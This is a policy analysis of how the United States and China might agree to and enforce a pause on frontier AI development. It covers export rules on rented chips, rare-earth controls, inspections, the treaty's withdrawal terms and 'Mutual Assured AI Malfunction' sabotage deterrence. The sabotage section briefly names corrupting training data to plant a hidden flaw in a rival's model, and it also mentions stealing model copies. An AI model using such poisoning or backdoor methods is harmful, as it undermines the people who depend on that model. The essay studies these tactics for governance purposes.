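### A freeze seen from Washington and from Beijing

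If both countries froze their models and chips today, the United States would stay about seven months ahead in models and keep its advantage in compute, but it would have to stop using that advantage to extend its lead. Daley argues that a country expecting a lasting, decisive lead would have no incentive to accept even monitoring.

Under a pause, China would accept second place, at least for a while, but it would stop falling further behind. Some of its leading researchers are not confident of catching up. In January, Justin Lin, who led Alibaba's Qwen models, put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking OpenAI or Anthropic within three to five years below 20%. Tang Jie of Zhipu AI warned that the gap might be widening, though Yao Shunyu of Tencent thought China could catch up within the same three to five years. If Lin is right, China has little to gain from an open race. But he was speaking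 for an industry that wants more chips, and the government may see its chances differently.

A pause on training alone would be less attractive to China because American companies could keep adding chips much faster than Chinese ones and would be further ahead in compute when the pause ended. Also freezing chips would remove that worry, though American chip makers would bear most of the cost.

A freeze would also leave Chinese companies with no newer American models to learn from. ChinaTalk estimates that China would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not learn from them. It concludes that the United States could slow down, even alone, and lose less of its lead than many people expect. This dependence would make a Chinese breakout slower and less tempting, and give Washington longer to detect one. But the estimate relies on limited evidence about distillation, and Chinese companies could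 still learn from models that are already public.

Another model, in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), suggests that the follower is harder to persuade to pause than the leader. It assumes that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. If the winner takes the whole prize, and the leader has a 73% chance of winning when both countries follow the same policy, then by the model's formulas the leader prefers a mutual pause if a catastrophe would be at least 0.4 times as bad as winning safely would be good. The follower prefers one only if a catastrophe would be at least 2.8 times as bad. If the leader's chance of winning is 95%, the leader would pause even while the follower raced, and the follower's threshold for a mutual pause rises to 3.9.

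The leader is so willing to pause in this model because both countries eventually continue with more precautions, and the leader will probably still win. That reasoning doesn't apply to a freeze with no end date, so Daley's objection applies more strongly to such a freeze than to a short pause for safety work.

The two governments also fear different things. Amodei worries that China could use a lead in AI to dominate democracies militarily, for example with drones. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) argues that an overwhelming American lead could make Beijing think it had little time left to act. He cites FP Analytics' 2025 warning that China might move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI before the advantage became permanent. If so, widening the lead to make a slowdown safer could make an attack more likely.

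Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that a close race would push companies to release models without enough testing and make governments reluctant to regulate them. It recommends a lead of 12 to 24 months. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a leader likewise takes more precautions when its closest rival is far behind, but the model does not include a rival that might go to war.

### What the leaders seem to believe

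Trump's claim that whoever wins AI wins implies a very high T, the payoff from breaking a pause while the other side keeps it. David Sacks, who has advised him on AI, said that the United States was only six to nine months ahead and that "every month counts". But 80,000 Hours points out that Sacks also pushed to loosen restrictions on Nvidia's sales abroad, which is hard to reconcile with that view.

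Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave the fullest version of the argument in 2024. In a passage reproduced in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, he wrote that "being months behind on AGI could mean being permanently left behind", and that breakout would therefore be too tempting for any treaty to survive. Anthropic took a more moderate view in its May paper, expecting a continuing contest with no point at which one side has conclusively won. Bauschard is more sceptical still, because a country also needs minerals, factories and trained soldiers to turn a better model into military power. If he and Anthropic are right, T is closer to 10 than to 100, and a pause needs much less monitoring than Aschenbrenner thought.

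It is also unclear how large a lead would make Americans comfortable with slowing down. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead would be far enough, and nobody had a clear answer. She concludes from American policy that the answer is "the larger, the better". She thinks people stay anxious even when benchmark results favour the US because they also worry about China's talent, electricity and data, which matter less than its shortage of chips. If she is right, a better estimate of the gap would do little to change the politics.

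There is less evidence about how Chinese leaders see the game. Xi's remarks about keeping AI under human control suggest he takes the danger seriously, but they don't show how much he thinks a lead would be worth. Anthropic says China's government strongly wants to become the leading AI power and that Chinese military strategists see AI as a way to overtake the United States. Anthropic competes with Chinese companies and lobbies for controls on them, but if its description is accurate, China's T may be high as well.

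Roussel and colleagues argue that governments and the public increasingly see AI as dangerous, which would make a pause more attractive. Polling in the United States supports their claim about the public. In February 2026, 63% of Americans told Pew that AI was advancing too quickly, and 2% said too slowly. Their evidence about governments is weaker because it relies on steps such as Joe Biden's 2023 order on AI safety, which Donald Trump revoked on his first day back in office.

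### Companies, other countries and elections

A two-player model treats each country as having a single set of preferences. In the United States, private companies do most of the racing, and each may fear the others more than it fears China. A president could prefer a mutual pause while several companies looked for ways around it. In the no-information case studied by Armstrong and colleagues, the risk of disaster rises from 50% with two teams to 80% with five. Governments can change the race among their own companies more easily than the race between countries, because they can make their own companies obey the law.

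A third country that kept developing AI during the pause would make R less valuable to both governments, though today it would need chips from the same few suppliers. Countries that host data centres or make chip equipment could also help one side cheat or help the other detect the cheating.

Elections affect how far other states can rely on a promise. Roussel and colleagues note that an American governing party has to think about the next presidential election, so it may favour short-term gains over the country's long-term interest. Jervis made the broader point that leaders of any state cannot bind their successors. Trump's term ends in January 2029, so Beijing would have to judge a five-year pause signed in 2027 by what it expected from his successor as well as from him.

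## What could be done to a state that breaks the agreement

If the American or Chinese government broke a pause, no court or police force could stop it. The United Nations Security Council can order sanctions, but China and the United States can each veto them. An agreement would therefore depend on what each side could do to the other, and on whether it could act before the violator's breakout time ran out. The table gives rough timings for a breakout time of six months.

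| Response | How soon it could start | Likely effect within six months | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| More inspections | About a week | Could expose the project, if the violator lets inspectors in | The work continues in the meantime |
| Resuming one's own development | Days | Narrows the violator's lead | A full race |
| Trade and chip restrictions | Days for rented chips, months for most goods | Slows a project that relies on foreign chips | A trade war |
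| Cyber sabotage | Hours, if hackers already have access | Delays the project, but nobody can predict for how long | Retaliation, possibly military |
| Military force | Hours to days | Destroys sites whose location is known | War between nuclear powers |

### Complaints and inspections

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues gives an accused government 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself, half the time that the Chemical Weapons Convention allows. If the government used all five days and the Executive Council then approved an inspection at once, inspectors could be inside about six days after the complaint.

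In six days, a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents could do about 30 times as much computation as the treaty allows for one training run, but only 6% of what was used to train Grok 4. The timetable would therefore work better for a treaty that banned only the largest training runs.

If the Council finds a violation, it can demand more monitoring, make the violator give up AI hardware or call for sanctions. But the violator could veto these measures. They are most useful when the accused government wants to prove its innocence, or when one of its companies cheated without its knowledge.

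The draft lets any member with credible evidence of a violation act alone, so a veto cannot block a response. The member should try sanctions first unless the matter is urgent, but it may go as far as launching cyberattacks, seizing chips or bombing a data centre. The draft calls these "Protective Actions".

### Resuming development

The simplest response is for the other states to resume training. Most proposals would leave the chips in place, so a developer could switch them from serving customers to training within days, though the training itself would take weeks or months.

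To make this threat credible, a government would have to stay ready to carry it out. The Soviet Union ended an informal moratorium on nuclear tests in September 1961 with a series of explosions it had clearly prepared in advance. The United States resumed underground tests two weeks later but did not resume atmospheric tests until the following April.

The threat to restart development would also deter China more than the United States. American developers have about 16 times as much compute as Chinese developers, so they would probably pull ahead again if both countries restarted. If the United States cheated, a Chinese restart would do much less to close the gap. Either response would end the pause and whatever safety it had provided.

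### The November rule on rented chips

Chip restrictions are probably the strongest peaceful pressure that Washington can put on Chinese developers. A rule from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, in force since 19 November 2026, is meant to stop Chinese companies from renting chips abroad to get round its export limits, according to the bureau's *News and Updates* (2026).

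A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that gives a Chinese company access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" (TPP):

**TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits per number**

An H100 does 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 15,840, and the threshold equals about 758 H100s. That many chips, running at 30% of their top speed in 8-bit arithmetic, would need about 25 days to reach the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP, but about 35 years to match the compute used to train Grok 4. A Chinese company that stays under the threshold can't train a frontier model on its rented chips, though it could still break a treaty as strict as the draft.

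National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the rule applies worldwide, counts the combined capacity of linked data centres and covers rentals through intermediaries. It can also apply to chips already installed if their owner starts renting them to a Chinese company. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) points out that the rule also covers other customers who train or supply models for Chinese companies. According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), if a data centre won't provide information about its customers, the government presumes that the supplier knows of a forbidden use.

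The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies that report on their shipments. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that Washington may restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion. Systems that recommend products or posts are exempt, which gives a Chinese company a reason to describe other work as a recommendation system.

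Data centre operators that already rent to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get permission. That is half the length of a six-month breakout. In an emergency, the US government could demand faster action, since operators can cut off a customer's access almost immediately.

### What the rule has done so far

The first reports suggest that the rule is slowing model releases. VOA cites a Reuters report of 26 November that Zhipu's next flagship model, GLM-5.5, was due that month but behind schedule. An unnamed source said the restrictions could delay it until early 2027 or later. Moonshot releases a major model roughly every six months, and a person familiar with the company said the interval could exceed a year if it lost all its overseas computing.

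The rule can hardly explain all of Zhipu's delay, because it had been in force for only a week and existing rentals could continue. American companies were also making it harder to distil their models. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that these efforts would affect post-training sooner, while the loss of rented chips would mainly affect the large pre-training runs behind flagship models.

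The larger Chinese companies expect trouble too. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the company's Hunyuan models would train more slowly and be updated later, according to Mint. But Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance are believed to have large stocks of Nvidia chips, as well as income from other businesses. Moonshot and other small developers need new models to attract investors, though middlemen might still find them chips in places such as Japan or Kazakhstan.

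A delay of several months would matter to companies that are only about seven months behind, but it is less clear that chip restrictions could stop a government from breaking a pause. If a project lost rented chips abroad that supplied a quarter of its computing, a six-month training run would take eight months. A secret project would more likely use chips inside China, so cutting off rentals would not slow it.

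The United States has also used up much of this threat by restricting chips before any agreement exists. It could ease the restrictions in return for a pause and threaten to restore them if China broke the agreement. BIS eased them in January 2026 by starting to consider sales of Nvidia's H200 to China case by case. Beijing then effectively blocked imports of the chip to encourage companies to buy Chinese ones. Access to American chips may therefore be a weaker reward than Washington assumes.

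Rented chips would be a safer reward for Washington to offer, because it could have them switched off if China cheated. Chinese officials would know this too and might prefer not to depend on rented chips.

### What China could do in return

China cannot respond with chip restrictions, because American developers do not depend on Chinese AI chips. But it refines most of the world's rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets, weapons and some chip-making equipment.

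The two countries used trade controls to pressure each other in 2025. On 29 September, BIS extended its export restrictions to companies at least half owned by those already on its lists. In October, China announced much wider controls on rare earths. By 1 November, Treasury Secretary Bessent had announced that the American rule would be suspended as part of trade negotiations. *White House Announces One-Year Suspension Of BIS Affiliates Rule* (Hill, 2025) reports that the suspension was to last a year and applied worldwide. China also suspended its October controls.

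This suggests that China could punish the United States for breaking a pause by restricting its supply of rare earths. A shortage would also hurt car makers, arms manufacturers and other users. It would do little to a data centre that was already running, so China probably couldn't stop a training run in time this way.

The American advantage is also shrinking. Mint reports that Huawei had a fifth of the Chinese market for AI processors in 2025, about double its share two years earlier. If UBS is right that domestic suppliers will provide nearly 90% of that market in 2028, cutting off foreign chips will hurt China much less. Paul Triolo, a consultant, told VOA that 2027 would be critical in showing whether Chinese systems can sustain long training runs. Chan expects the gap with American models to widen at first, but he also expects the shift to domestic chips to make China less vulnerable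 later.

The United States could still restrict China's access to the foreign machines its chip factories need, though this would take years to have its full effect. Enforcement is also slow. The American company Applied Materials illegally sent chip-making equipment worth about $126 million to China through South Korea in 2021 and 2022, and the US Bureau of Industry and Security announced a $252 million penalty in February 2026.

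### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose a faster and more dangerous form of pressure, the threat of sabotage. They expect that a state would sabotage a rival's AI project before letting the rival gain overwhelming power, and that this threat could deter both sides from seeking such power. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, in which neither nuclear power attacks because the other could still destroy it in return.

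The attacks would escalate in steps, from covert sabotage to open cyberattacks, then strikes on data centres and finally attacks on other targets. Each step would give the other side a chance to back down. Choussat and Khoja mention two covert methods: corrupting training data to plant a hidden flaw in the model, and damaging chips with malicious software. The precedent for the second method is Stuxnet, which the United States and Israel reportedly used to wreck Iranian uranium centrifuges in about 2010.

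MAIM does not require a treaty. Hendrycks and colleagues call a voluntary moratorium toothless, because armed forces want many of the abilities it would ban and each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret. But MAIM's threats of sabotage could also back up a written agreement.

However, sabotage may not do enough damage. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) notes that developers watch a model's performance closely during training and can go back to an earlier saved copy if something goes wrong. Stuxnet probably affected only about 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached, and an attack on chips might affect no larger a share before the operator turned off the power. In war games that the essay's author had seen, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed both projects but did not stop them.

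Sabotage could still help enforce a pause if the delay it caused gave the other government time to respond in other ways. But if the violator was close to finishing and believed that success would bring lasting dominance, it would probably repair the damage and continue.

*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, quotes a related objection from RAND researchers. They argue that threatening to destroy a state's AI project gives the state little reason to stop, because it loses the project either way. This objection is weaker under a mutual pause. A state that complies gives up its project, but its rival stops too, while a state that cheats may lose both its project and the pause.

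### Where to draw the line

For MAIM to work, each state has to know what would provoke an attack. Hendrycks has suggested that the trigger should be fully automated AI research by thousands of AI systems. MIRI objects that waiting until then would be too late, since such research might produce a decisive advantage before anyone could respond. A developer could also approach that point by giving AI a little more of the research each month, so that no single step seemed to justify an attack.

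A foreign government would find it hard to see how close a rival was. Training a model to write better programs may make it better at AI research too, with no outward sign. A new algorithm also has no physical form for a saboteur to attack.

Hendrycks and colleagues hope that the threat of sabotage would persuade rivals to accept inspections. MIRI calls this circular, because a state would need the inspections to know when to carry out its threat. It recommends setting the threshold earlier, when advanced chips are manufactured or concentrated in large data centres.

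Hendrycks and Khoja reply that automated research would probably need months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to act. They also argue that a vague threat can still work. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and nobody has tried to find out how destructive it would have to be. But a dangerous training run might be harder to recognise than a blackout across half the country, because it could look like ordinary business.

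A pause could solve part of this problem. If both governments had agreed to register every large group of chips, an unregistered data centre would be a clear violation, whatever was running inside it. Neither government would have to guess how good the other's models were before responding.

Supporters of MAIM also want data centres to stay vulnerable. Hendrycks and Khoja warn that a state that heavily protected its AI projects might seem to be preparing to race. Other researchers at RAND favour resilience instead. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy*, want to deter conflict by making AI development more resilient. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, combines resilience with mutual restraint as an alternative to threats of preventive war.

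Well-protected data centres would make it safer for a state to cheat on a pause, but vulnerable ones could tempt a government to attack on weak evidence of cheating.

### Bombing a data centre

The draft treaty would allow military attacks as a last resort. It cites the American and Israeli strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025 and the bombing of Iraq in 1998, after Iraq obstructed weapons inspectors. Neither Iran nor Iraq had nuclear weapons. The threat of attack might be believable against a small state hosting a secret AI project, but it is much less believable between the United States and China.

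*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* makes the same point about the two countries' nuclear weapons. The 2026 paper also suggests that leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which would make them less likely to start a preventive war over it. That would reduce the danger of war but also make the threat of force less useful for enforcing a pause.

Even a cyberattack could escalate. Wildeford and Delaney note in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that American nuclear policy in 2018 left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. They think Chinese leaders might rather risk American dominance than nuclear war. An attack might also fail, because the violator could rebuild the site or move the training elsewhere.

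Hendrycks and colleagues propose building large data centres far from cities, so that an attack on one would kill fewer people. Many are not, including xAI's Colossus 1, which is in Memphis, a city of about 600,000 people. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) also raises the problem of how a government could show that it meant to strike only data centres.

Under the draft treaty, members should not treat a measured Protective Action as a provocation or retaliate against it. Either government would probably ignore this clause if missiles hit its territory. The Executive Council would review the attack afterwards, but the attacker could veto a finding against itself.

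### Leaving the agreement

A state could also withdraw openly. The draft treaty has no end date, but a member may leave if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests. It must give 12 months' notice, compared with 90 days under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

During those months, it would have to hand over or disable all its registered groups of chips and its equipment for making advanced chips. Afterwards the remaining members could still attack it if they had credible evidence that it was trying to build superintelligence. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that these terms go beyond earlier treaties. They also note that North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and kept building nuclear weapons despite sanctions.

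The withdrawal terms are so harsh that few governments that wanted to leave would follow them. The United States would have to shut down the data centres behind much of its economy, so a president who wanted to race to develop AI would do better to stay in the treaty and cheat, or to expel the inspectors and keep the chips. A milder clause might work better. It could let a departing state keep its chips but require it to admit inspectors and obey the limits during a year's notice, which would give the other side time to prepare.

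### Why nobody can take back a finished model

Most of these responses have to work before the violator finishes training, because a trained model is a file that can be copied quickly, and inspectors could not be sure that every copy had been deleted. Under the INF Treaty, by contrast, inspectors could watch a missile being destroyed and subtract it from the total.

If a violator agreed to delete its model, inspectors could watch an engineer erase every known copy, but they couldn't show that nobody had kept another. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* warns that states might have to go back to weaker models if the existing ones could automate AI research, and that this would be difficult to verify. A hidden copy could shorten the next breakout by helping to build its own successor, even with limited compute.

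The other government could still restrict the chips that run the model. An unregistered group of chips might be enough to run one copy, but tens of thousands of copies would need a large data centre. Scher and colleagues accept that once a dangerous model exists, governments would have to control inference as well as training, which would require more intrusive inspections.

The other government might also steal a copy of the model. This could restore the balance between the two countries, but both would then have a model the pause was supposed to prevent.
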